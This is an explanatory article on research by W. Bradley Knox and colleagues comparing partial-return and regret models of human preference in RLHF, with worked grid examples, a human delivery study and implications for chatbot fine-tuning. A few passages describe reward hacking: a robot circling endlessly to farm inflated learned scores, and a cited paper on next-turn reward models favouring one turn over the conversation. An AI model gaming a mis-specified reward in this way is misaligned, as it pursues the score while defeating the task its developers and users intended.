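# Partial return versus regret: the work of W. Bradley Knox, Scott Niekum's SCALAR Lab and colleagues on models of human preference

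## Two models of how people compare behaviours

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In one common form, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. A program estimates from many such choices what the person values, and training steers the system towards behaviour that scores well on that estimate. Researchers have used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and companies have used it to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT.

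To infer people's values from their choices, the program needs an assumption about how they choose. The standard assumption is that people prefer whichever piece of behaviour collects more reward. W. Bradley Knox and several co-authors think this is mostly wrong, and argue that people judge how far each piece falls short of the best decisions available. A program with the wrong assumption can misread sincere choices and so train a system to do something its judges never wanted.

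Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved some results about it and tested it on human choices. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2024. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) then examined what happens when a program assumes that people compare behaviours by partial return but they actually compare them by regret. It appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024.

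Knox is a research associate professor at UT Austin. He shared first authorship of the 2022 paper with Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, who was at UT Austin at the time and was second author of the 2023 paper. Serena Booth, Peter Stone and Scott Niekum worked on both papers. Niekum directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR) at UMass Amherst. Some of the work took place in that lab, but Knox is not a member.

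### From choices to a reward function

In a simple example, a robot crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. Its *state* is the square it stands on, its *actions* are moves to neighbouring squares, and its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* scores every step. If each step scores −1 and the task ends at the goal, the policy that collects the most reward takes the shortest route. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 can scale down the reward of each later step. At 0.9, a reward two steps ahead counts for 81% of its size, while at 0 only the immediate reward counts. Knox's papers mostly set it to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

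In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes the reward function. In RLHF the person giving feedback has it in mind, and the learning program sees only that person's choices. (Both models of choice take for granted that people have something like a reward function in mind at all.)

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, and most later work follows their set-up. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Each clip showed a *segment*, a short run of states and actions. The contractors could mark one segment as better, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Meanwhile, a neural network estimated the reward function from the choices so far,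 and the agent practised to maximise the estimated reward. The agent's new behaviour supplied new clips, though people judged less than 1% of what it did.

The estimating step searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. For each candidate reward function, the program computes how probable each recorded choice would be if the person had that function in mind. It then takes the negative logarithm of each probability as a penalty and adds up the penalties. A choice with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. If the person called a pair equal, the program adds half the penalty for each of the two possible choices. The total is the cross-entropy loss, and the program adjusts the candidate until the loss stops falling.

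This recipe also needs a *preference model*, which turns a candidate reward function into the probability of a choice. Knox and colleagues point out that the loss has no definite meaning without one. The main algorithms in their first paper all minimise this same loss and differ only in how they compute the probabilities.

### Partial return

Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within each segment, a sum that Knox's papers call the *partial return*, and let the difference between the two sums set the odds:

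P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The formula often appears in another form, in which each segment gets a weight equal to e raised to its sum, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the first segment's weight gives the logistic version.

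Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. The logistic curve implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. People err more often than that, so in their 2017 program they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Partial return remains the usual model. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a new learning method for segment preferences, attributes it to most existing work, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reading of preferences as common for language models. But regret has become more accepted, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the mainstream options.

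Knox and colleagues objected that the sum of rewards covers only what happens inside the segment. It leaves out how promising the situation was at the start and at the end, and whether a good result came from a good decision or from luck.

### Regret

The alternative needs two more quantities. The *state value*, V(s), is the total future reward that someone in state s can expect if every later decision is optimal. On the grid, a square seven steps from the goal has a value of −7. The *optimal advantage* of an action, A(s, a), measures how much that action gives up compared with the best one available:

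A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose the robot is seven steps from the goal and moves away from it. The move has a reward of −1 and leaves eight steps to go, so Q is −9 and the advantage is −9 − (−7) = −2. A move towards the goal also has a reward of −1 but leaves six steps, so Q is −7 and the advantage is 0. An optimal action always has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage.

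The *regret* of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The regret preference model keeps the logistic formula and puts advantages where the rewards were:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(sum of optimal advantages in 1 − sum of optimal advantages in 2)

which is the same as logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

Both papers illustrate the difference with a pair of two-step segments on a grid. The agent moves away from the goal in the first segment and towards it in the second. Every step has a reward of −1, so both partial returns are −2 and the standard formula gives each segment a probability of 0.5, meaning that a person should be indifferent. Each step in the wrong direction has an advantage of −2, so the first segment has a regret of 4, while the second has a regret of 0. The regret formula therefore gives the second segment a probability of logistic(4),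 about 0.98. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will agree with the regret formula. Almost all readers probably will, but their intuition is not yet evidence about how people label data.

When nothing is left to chance, regret takes a simpler form that shows what it adds to partial return. The value of Q is then just the reward of the step plus the value of the next state, so the regret of one step is V(this state) − reward − V(next state). Over two steps, from s0 through s1 to s2, the sum is

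[V(s0) − r0 − V(s1)] + [V(s1) − r1 − V(s2)] = V(s0) − (r0 + r1) − V(s2)

The value of the middle state cancels, and the same happens in a segment of any length. What remains is

regret = start value − partial return − end value

For the segment that heads away from the goal, this gives −7 − (−2) − (−9) = 4, and for the other, −7 − (−2) − (−5) = 0, as before. Partial return is one of the three terms, so the regret model includes what the standard model uses, along with the values of the segment's start and end states.

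A second example in the first paper shows how much those two terms can matter. One segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts with a car about to crash, but the driver escapes with a scrape along the wall. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the segments, so partial return favours the first segment. Regret favours the second, on the paper's assumption that the driver there did the best thing possible. The escaping car ends in a far better state than it started in, while the other car ends in a far worse one.

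The extra terms in the regret model require more computation during learning. The learning program can quickly add up the rewards under a candidate reward function, but state values depend on what optimal behaviour would be under that function. Calculating them exactly means solving the whole task again each time the candidate changes. In his talk slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox calls this the model's main downside.

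### The correction for luck

The simple formula for regret can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred. Buyers lose 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy, and the value of the starting state is 0. If the ticket wins, the partial return is 98 and the formula gives a regret of 0 − 98 − 0 = −98. It therefore rates buying the ticket as far better than not buying, which has a regret of 0.

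Knox and colleagues fix this by measuring the luck in each step and adding it back. Luck is the step's actual value (its reward plus the value of the next state) minus the action's expected value, Q. For the winning ticket, luck is 98 − (−1) = 99, and the corrected regret is −98 + 99 = 1. For a losing ticket, the simple formula gives 2, luck is −1, and the corrected regret is again 1. The buyer gets the same score for the same mistake, whether or not the ticket wins. Algebraically, the outcome cancels and leaves V(s) − Q(s, a), the negative of the optimal advantage, so the general definition already contains the correction.

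The 2022 paper remarked that the uncorrected form might suit people who judge by the outcomes they see. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) treated it as a preference model in its own right. They reverse its sign and call the result the *change in expected return*, which is partial return plus end value minus start value. It equals negated regret in deterministic tasks but differs from it in stochastic ones.

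### Where the two models agree

Partial return and regret give identical probabilities in the special case where the task involves no chance, both segments start in the same state, and both end the task. The start values are then equal and cancel, and the end values are both 0 because no reward follows the end of a task, so only the partial returns remain. If people compared only complete attempts from the same starting point, the choice between the two models would not matter in tasks without chance.

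In the 2017 set-up, by contrast, segments generally began in different states, as Christiano and colleagues note. A clip of one or two seconds also usually stopped partway through the task. Some of their tasks gave little or no reward along the way, which is where the two models diverge most. In Atari games with sparse rewards, often neither clip contained any reward, so a simulated judge that followed partial return exactly could only report a tie. Chess is an even clearer example, because every move before the last scores zero. Under partial return, a person comparing two clips from the middle of a game should have no preference, even if one shows a player losing a queen for nothing.

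The 2017 results contain another hint that people judge a clip by where it leads. On some tasks, agents that learned from human choices did better than agents that learned from the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human feedback might provide a "better-shaped" reward, one that guides the agent more directly. Judging clips by where they lead would produce that effect, but the experiments did not test this explanation, and others are possible.

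### What the regret model assumes

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind their model. The model uses the same logistic rule as the standard model. The rule has a long history in economics and psychology, where it is named after Luce and Shepard. Doubts about it, such as the worry that led Christiano and colleagues to add random answers, apply equally to both models, so they give no reason to favour either.

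The regret model also assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour, and this is its assumption most open to challenge. *SP3O* identifies it as the main one, since evaluators must know the advantage function or be able to estimate it. Anyone can do this on a small grid, but a beginner at chess may mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder. Knox and colleagues concede that the assumption becomes less true as expertise falls, but reply that research on learning from demonstrations has long made a similar assumption, that people can show a machine optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts such methods, but it doesn't solve the problem of beginners' poor judgement.

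Finally, the model assumes that people judge decisions and disregard luck, so they would mark down the lottery player who happened to win. Knox and colleagues are unsure of this. They suspect that people can judge by either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

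## The first paper: what preferences can reveal and how 50 people gave them

Knox and colleagues first worked out what a learning program could infer if people followed each model exactly. They then collected choices from real people to see which model fits those choices better.

### Identifiability

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, so even unlimited data can leave a learner unsure what someone values. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward in a task doesn't change which route is best.

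Knox and colleagues therefore don't require preferences to reveal the exact reward function. They call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited choices that follow it determine which policies are optimal. More precisely, suppose a dataset contains every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, and a learner that assumes the correct preference model finds the reward function and discount factor that best fit the choices. The model is identifiable if every best fit has the same optimal policies as the person's own reward function, in any task and at any segment length.

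Regret passes this test. A best-fitting reward function must reproduce every choice probability, so it must rank all the segments in the same order as the person does. A segment's regret is never below 0, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are those with only optimal actions. Because the dataset contains every segment, these include every optimal action in every state. A policy is optimal if it uses only those actions, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same optimal policies.

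The proof doesn't depend on the logistic formula. People only have to choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and the proof still holds if they choose it every time. But they have to judge regret correctly, which requires true beliefs about the environment, an objection Marklund and Van Roy (2024) raise in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

### Three failures of partial return

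Partial return can fail the same test in three ways. One arises only if people never make errors, and Knox and colleagues illustrate it with a gamble.

Suppose a person can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 at even odds. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the best decision is to take it. If the prize is only 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and playing safe is best. But someone who compares segments by partial return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Because these preferences are the same in both cases, a machine can't learn from them whether to gamble, however many it collects.

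Regret gives different choices in the two cases. With a prize of 11, the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, playing safe has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5. Without the correction for luck, this would not work, because regret would rank the three outcomes just as partial return does.

Knox and colleagues connect the example to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another, and decisions under risk depend on that difference. Preferences between gambles can reveal it.

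Errors can also reveal them, if the errors follow the logistic rule. A person would then choose playing safe over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. That difference would show up with unlimited data, but not in any realistic dataset. Knox and colleagues call relying on such a precise form of human error an undesirable crutch, which seems right.

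They also tested the problem on small simulated grids where some squares held a gamble. The regret model learned near-optimal behaviour on every grid from 3,000 computer-generated choices on each. The partial return model failed on all ten grids where the gamble won 1,000 or lost 50, even when the choices included logistic noise. The noise revealed little because the logistic rule almost never produces an error when outcomes differ by that much.

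The same failure can occur without randomness. Suppose giving up immediately yields a reward of −10, and finishing the task takes two steps. Finishing is better if each step yields −4, but giving up is better if each yields −6. Someone who compares single steps by partial return will rank every ordinary step above giving up in both cases. Longer segments don't solve this in general, because a similar task exists for any fixed length.

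The second failure affects noisy and noiseless choices alike. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the partial returns of two three-step segments by 3c each, so the difference between them and the choice probabilities stay the same. But the best behaviour may change. On a grid where each step has a reward of −1, the robot should hurry to the goal. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the robot should now avoid the goal for as long as it can. Pairs of equal length cannot distinguish these two reward functions if people choose by partial return, but they can if people choose by regret, because the constant changes which actions are optimal.

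This matters only when attempts at a task can differ in length. If every attempt takes the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to all of them and the best policy doesn't change. Researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length, and Knox and colleagues suspect they do so partly because of this problem.

Another repair they offer is to include steps after the task has ended. They treat a finished task as remaining in an *absorbing state*, where the reward is fixed at 0. A segment with three real steps can then be paired with one that has a single real step followed by two empty ones. Adding c to each real step's reward raises the first segment's sum by 3c and the second's by c, so people's choices now carry information about the constant. This repair assumes that people place no value on the time after a task ends, which could be wrong if finishing early frees a robot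 for other useful work.

The third failure concerns segments of one step, and again it doesn't depend on noise. The partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward, so it ignores the discount factor, which can determine what behavior is best. For example, a reward of 10 that arrives four steps from now is worth about 6.6 now at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 4.1 at 0.8. If the alternative is a reward of 5 now, waiting is better at 0.9 but not at 0.8. The regret of a single step includes the value of what follows, so it does depend on the discount factor.

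A designer can avoid this failure by supplying the discount factor, which Skalse and colleagues took as given. But Knox and colleagues note that people don't usually discount the future at a constant rate, so there may be no single correct value. This also limits what regret can recover in practice, since the proof assumes that one exists.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) builds on these results, citing regret's advantage in identifiability and using a similar approach for tasks with several goals. The constant-shift problem is probably the most important of the three failures in practice, because it persists even with noise and affects ordinary tasks that end on success. The theory shows that regret-based choices would be more informative, but not that people make such choices.

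### The delivery study

To study real choices, Knox and colleagues built a simple game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 by 10 grid. An ordinary move lowers the score by 1, and a move on brick lowers it by 2. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game.

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers taught them the rewards as dollar amounts and told them to get the best financial outcome for the van. The workers practised on several maps and drove twice on the map used in the study. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. They could prefer one segment, call the two the same or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

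The researchers had chosen the rewards, so they could check what a program learned against them. This is a strength, but it makes the study less like ordinary RLHF, where people bring their own values. The instructions may also have encouraged people to think about the whole trip rather than the three moves in front of them, which would favour the regret model.

The researchers collected data from 143 people and kept 50. They removed 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Partial return and regret both treat hitting a sheep as a disaster, so removing these people doesn't obviously favour either model. However, the regret model depends on people recognising good decisions, and the 50 who remained were better at this than the original group. On the other hand, the researchers had designed the game so that bad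 moves were easy to spot but the best moves were often hard to find.

The final dataset contained 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. The map allows nearly 30 million pairs of three-move segments, so even for this small game, the data fell far short of the complete dataset used in the proofs. For the first batch of 1,437 preferences, the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. These pairs make the comparison more revealing, but the gap between the models might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

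They collected the second batch only to help partial return. It included pairs in which only one segment ended the game and pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. The segments that ended early include steps after termination, which fix the constant-shift problem.

### What the choices looked like

In one test, the researchers checked whether people's choices are affected by the change in state value from a segment's start to its end, which partial return ignores. They looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, so partial return alone could not explain any variation in people's choices. Two differences, −1 and −2, had enough suitable pairs. In both groups, people tended to prefer the segment with the better change in state value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). The correlation is moderate, but it is strong evidence against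 the idea that people consider only the rewards within a segment.

The researchers also used the cross-entropy loss described earlier to measure how well each model predicted people's choices from the true rewards. They fitted a scaling factor for the rewards on part of the data and tested each model on the rest. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to a person's actual choice.

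| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts people's preferences modestly better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Even an ideal model would fall short of a probability of 1, because people are inconsistent and each pair they rate as equal adds at least 0.69 to the total loss.

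The last row shows a model that can give any weight to the start value, the partial return and the end value. The partial return model achieves about half of this model's improvement over chance, and the regret model achieves more than four fifths. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the fitted weights were −0.53 for the start value and 0.94 for the end value. The regret model sets these to −1 and 1, while the partial return model sets both to 0. People therefore seem to have counted the end state's value almost fully, but the start state's value only about half.

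The researchers also added a constant chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, but it made no difference to the losses.

The delivery game involves no chance, so its data cannot show whether people judge decisions (regret) or outcomes (the change in expected return), as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later acknowledged. The data support both models equally well, but only regret, which corrects for luck, solves the gamble problem.

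### Learning the rewards

Predicting choices better is useful only if it leads to better behaviour, so the researchers also used each model to learn reward functions. For regret, they first needed a way to avoid solving the whole game again for every candidate reward function.

They did this with *successor features*, which record what a policy is expected to encounter from each state onwards. Suppose a policy makes six ordinary moves and collects one coin on the way from a certain square to the destination. With the true rewards, its value from that square is 6 × (−1) + 1 + 50 = 45. If a candidate reward function gives −2 for a move and 20 for arrival but leaves the coin at 1, the same counts give 6 × (−2) + 1 + 20 = 9. The program needs to count only once for each policy, and can then calculate the policy's value under any candidate with simple arithmetic.

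Before learning began, the program generated random reward functions and found the best policy for each, which gave a library of 70 policies for the delivery map. It then estimated the optimal values for each candidate reward function by taking a smooth average over the library, weighted towards the policies that did best under that candidate. The smoothness makes the candidate easier to adjust. The researchers removed any policy that was optimal under the true rewards, so the library didn't contain the answer.

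The method is still slower than adding up rewards, because the program must first build the library and then evaluate many policies at each stage of learning. The loss also tended to fluctuate during training, so the researchers kept the candidate with the lowest loss instead of the last one. The method also needs a list of features. The delivery game has only six, but a complex task might not have an obvious list, and a good library of policies for it may be hard to find. Knox and colleagues suggest ways to extend the method to neural networks but did not test them in this paper.

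Knox and colleagues first compared the models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps with computer-generated choices. Each model learned from choices that followed its own formula, so its assumptions about those choices were correct. Regret reached near-optimal performance on more maps at every dataset size from 3 to 3,000 preferences, with and without noise. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 86% of the comparisons, all but the two with just 3 preferences. In one count, regret succeeded on 83 maps and partial return on 73 after 30 preferences. After 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91.

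These segments were three steps long, and regret's lead depended partly on their length. In another test with noiseless choices, the two models did about equally well on segments of 20 steps. Partial return improved markedly as segments grew longer, while regret showed no clear trend.

In another test, Knox and colleagues gave each model choices that followed the other's formula. Both models did worse than on their own data, but the partial return model did better on regret-based choices than the regret model did on choices based on partial return. The regret model's performance may therefore suffer more when people's choices don't fit its formula. Knox and colleagues are not worried by this because people don't appear to follow partial return, but people don't follow regret exactly either.

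The researchers split the 1,812 human preferences into training sets of different sizes. When a set contained roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although regret usually scored slightly higher. The differences in score were significant at every size they tested except the smallest. All the sets came from the same 50 people and the same map, so the tests give little evidence of how far the result extends to other tasks. When the researchers applied the learned rewards to 100 new maps with the same rules, regret did better at some training sizes and about the same at others.

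The second batch of preferences was essential for partial return. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 with the first batch alone, while regret scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset gave the same two scores. Partial return scored so low because of the constant-shift problem. In the first batch, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so a program that assumed partial return could not determine whether an extra move was good or bad.

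Once the data included those pairs, partial return worked well with a few hundred preferences, even though it described people's choices less accurately. It had also succeeded in much larger systems. In his talk slides, Knox lists the reason for that success as a question for further work.

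## The second paper: an advantage function mistaken for a reward

The second paper tries to explain why methods that assume partial return work so well if people don't choose that way. Knox and colleagues argue that engineers who use these methods may be learning optimal advantages without knowing it, and that optimal advantages happen to work well as rewards.

The argument starts from the premise that people choose by regret. A computer following the regret formula made all the choices in the experiments. The experiments therefore show what would happen if the regret model were right, but give no new evidence that it is.

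### What the program learns

The two preference models differ only in whether they add up each step's reward or its optimal advantage. Fitting the partial return model means finding the step scores that best match people's choices, but the choices alone don't establish that those scores are rewards. If people choose by regret, the best-fitting scores are approximately optimal advantages. The engineer then treats them as rewards and trains an agent to collect the highest total.

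An engineer who recognised the scores as advantages could skip that training and have the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state, which Knox and colleagues call acting greedily. This is also much simpler than the regret algorithm in their first paper, which had to keep estimating state values. But it produces no reward function, and a reward function might carry over better to an environment that works differently.

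### Why exact advantages do no harm

On the grid from earlier, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. Suppose an agent receives these numbers as rewards. It can never collect a total above 0, because no single reward is above 0. It can always collect exactly 0, because every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0. The value of every state is therefore 0, and the value of an action is

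Q(s, a) = A(s, a) + discount factor × 0 = A(s, a)

The best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and it is also a best action under the person's own reward function. The discount factor used in training only multiplies 0, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it.

Advantages also make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to add rewards to a task without changing the best policy. One safe way is to give each state a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. They proved that other additions can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

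If each state's potential is its state value, a move towards the goal from seven steps away earns −1 + (−6) − (−7) = 0, and a move away earns −1 + (−8) − (−7) = −2. These new rewards are the optimal advantages. Every move earns −1 under the original rewards, so the agent has to find the goal before it can learn which moves were good. With advantages as rewards, it can tell whether a move was good as soon as it makes it. This could be why some of Christiano and colleagues' agents learned better from human choices than from the task's own reward.

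### How errors do harm

In practice the program learns only approximate advantages, and small errors can have large effects. Imagine two squares, A and B, with a goal next to B. From A, the robot can only move to B. From B, it can finish at the goal or go back to A. Every move has a true reward of −1, but the program has learned scores that are all 1.1 too high:

| Move | Exact advantage | Learned score |
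|---|---:|---:|
| A to B | 0 | 1.1 |
| B to goal | 0 | 1.1 |
| B to A | −2 | −0.9 |

The highest-scoring move from B is still the one to the goal, so a greedy robot finishes the task. But each lap from B to A and back adds −0.9 + 1.1 = 0.2 to the total score, so with a discount factor of 1, a robot trained to maximise that total will circle forever.

A lower discount factor can prevent this. At 0.9, endless laps are worth about 0.47 and the goal is worth 1.1, so the robot finishes. At 0.99, the laps are worth about 9.5, so the robot circles again.

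This is the constant-shift problem from the first paper, so comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal the error. It also resembles some well-known older bugs in reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues traced to added rewards that did not come from a potential. An error of 1.1 per move accumulates around a loop, whereas changes in potential cancel out if there is no discounting.

One remedy is to subtract each state's highest score from all the scores in that state. In the example, this restores the exact advantages. Knox and colleagues tried it on 90 small grids and found no difference between acting greedily and using the adjusted scores as rewards, as the theory predicts.

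They advise against it, though. Anyone sure enough of the regret model to make this adjustment could act greedily instead. If people choose by partial return, the adjustment could also ruin the result. On an ordinary grid, the program would correctly learn a reward of −1 for every move, and the adjustment would change each of these rewards to 0. The robot would then earn the same total reward whether or not it reached the goal.

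The other remedy is to follow the end of a task with the first paper's empty steps, which always score 0. Suppose one segment goes from B to the goal and then has an empty step, while another goes from A to B to the goal. Both have a regret of 0, so a person should choose each half the time. The inflated scores add up to 1.1 for the first and 2.2 for the second. With those totals, people would be expected to choose the second 75% of the time. Because people don't do this, the program has to lower its scores.

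Knox and colleagues tested this remedy on 30 random grids with three-move segments. When they included the extra steps, agents that used the scores as rewards did significantly better at every dataset size except the smallest (300 preferences). Greedy agents did about equally well with or without the extra steps. A figure caption in both versions of the paper attributes the improvement to the greedy agents, but this contradicts the main text and the theory, so the caption probably swaps the labels. The extra steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

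The remaining errors can still bias an agent towards or against finishing. Without discounting, an agent will never finish if any loop has a positive total score, and will always finish if every loop has a negative one. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that using the scores as rewards would do at least as well as acting greedily on them when this bias suited the task, and no better when it didn't.

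Knox and colleagues checked the prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 grids of at most ten squares. They report in the longer version of the paper that the two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, 73 of which went as predicted. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. The same grids seem to have suggested the prediction, so the test isn't fully independent, but the reasoning behind the prediction is sound. Knox and colleagues don't explain what makes the loop totals positive or negative, so an engineer can't rely on the bias being helpful.

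A final experiment tested whether approximate advantages still speed up learning. In 100 grid tasks, agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true rewards. Always choosing the action with the highest approximate advantage was better still, since it needed no trial and error.

These results probably make the learned scores look somewhat better than they are. Each set of scores came from 100,000 noiseless choices, far more than the delivery study collected from people. The researchers had also tuned the Q-learning settings on learned scores rather than the true rewards.

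Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantages for rewards is usually not ruinous, which may explain why the standard method has done so well. But they warn readers not to "close your eyes, clench your teeth, and put your faith in" partial return. Even with the extra steps, the learned scores often contain an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or prolonging it. Knox and colleagues consider this especially important because RLHF was then the main safeguard for language models.

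### Chatbots and the missing discount factor

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. To fine-tune InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, developers had people rank several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. The developers used these comparisons to train a program to score responses, then trained InstructGPT further to make high-scoring responses more likely. Other developers used much the same approach for Sparrow and Llama 2.

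Here the state is the conversation so far and the action is a whole response, so each segment contains one action. A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens. Some training methods treat each token as a separate decision, but the argument concerns only the exchanges with the user.

If the scores are rewards, the chatbot should maximise their sum over the conversation. Standard fine-tuning instead treats each response as a separate problem and maximises only that response's score, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this choice unexplained and point out that it contradicts how reward functions normally work in tasks with several steps.

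Suppose a user makes a vague request. The chatbot can guess what the user means, which gives an immediate reward of 3 and leads to 2 more later. Or it can ask a clarifying question, which gives nothing now but leads to 8 later. Someone who chooses by partial return prefers the guess, so the chatbot learns to guess. The question has an advantage of 0 and the guess has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3, so someone who chooses by regret prefers the question, and the chatbot learns to ask it.

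The fine-tuning algorithm is the same in both cases. Under the regret model, the highest-scoring response is the best one for the whole conversation, because the person already takes the future into account when choosing. The engineer doesn't need to assume a discount factor of 0.

If the conversation ends after one response, the two models make identical predictions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the value of the starting state cancels when two segments share that state. Both responses answer the same prompt, so only the difference in reward remains. The dispute therefore matters for chatbots only if a response affects what happens later in the conversation.

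In their conference slides, Knox and colleagues hypothesize that people who rate chatbot responses choose by regret, but they did not test this on such people. To do so, raters would have to imagine how the rest of a conversation might go, which is much harder than seeing which way a van should turn.

There is also some evidence against the hypothesis. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that training on scores for the next turn favours that turn at the expense of the whole conversation. This shouldn't happen if raters judged regret correctly and the program learned it exactly. The regret model gives standard fine-tuning a more coherent justification, but that doesn't mean raters actually choose according to regret.

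Knox (2023) argued in a December talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, that the new interpretation matters once segments contain more than one response, even if the algorithm stays the same. With a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first response. It therefore rates two segments as equal if they start with the same response, even when one goes on to give excellent advice and the other dangerous advice. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the responses, so it can rate the two segments differently.

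An engineer could avoid this by choosing a higher discount factor, but comparisons of single responses can't show which factor is right. Learning a true reward function from regret-based choices would remove the need to guess. But the program would have to estimate optimal behaviour in open-ended conversation every time it adjusted the rewards, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is a hard research problem.

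### How developers use longer interactions now

Knox's point about longer segments has had limited practical effect so far, because developers still mostly train chatbots on one response at a time. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting each training conversation off after the user's first message. An AI judge calibrated against human ratings then compared the model's response with a fixed alternative.

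Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnWise* that openly published training recipes also consist mainly of single-turn data. They added 10,000 longer, synthetic conversations to the preference data of Olmo 3, an open language model. A judge then compared the model's responses late in a conversation with its responses to the same requests asked alone. The judge preferred the late responses 41.2% of the time, up from 35.0% without the added conversations.

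But longer conversations don't necessarily mean longer segments. Graf and colleagues lengthened their conversations by adding earlier exchanges before an existing prompt, so each pair still compared two final responses. The original Olmo 3 data already contained 10,000 multi-turn pairs alongside 250,000 others, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For half of those 250,000, the developers treated a stronger model's response as better than a weaker one's, and for the rest they used an AI judge. A theory of how people choose does not directly apply to such data.

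Comparisons of longer behaviour are more common for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes a reward model that learns to rank good attempts at a task above poor ones. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a language model picks the safer of two complete attempts, and its choices become training rewards. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) supplies pairs of attempts for testing reward models and suggests using such pairs for training too.

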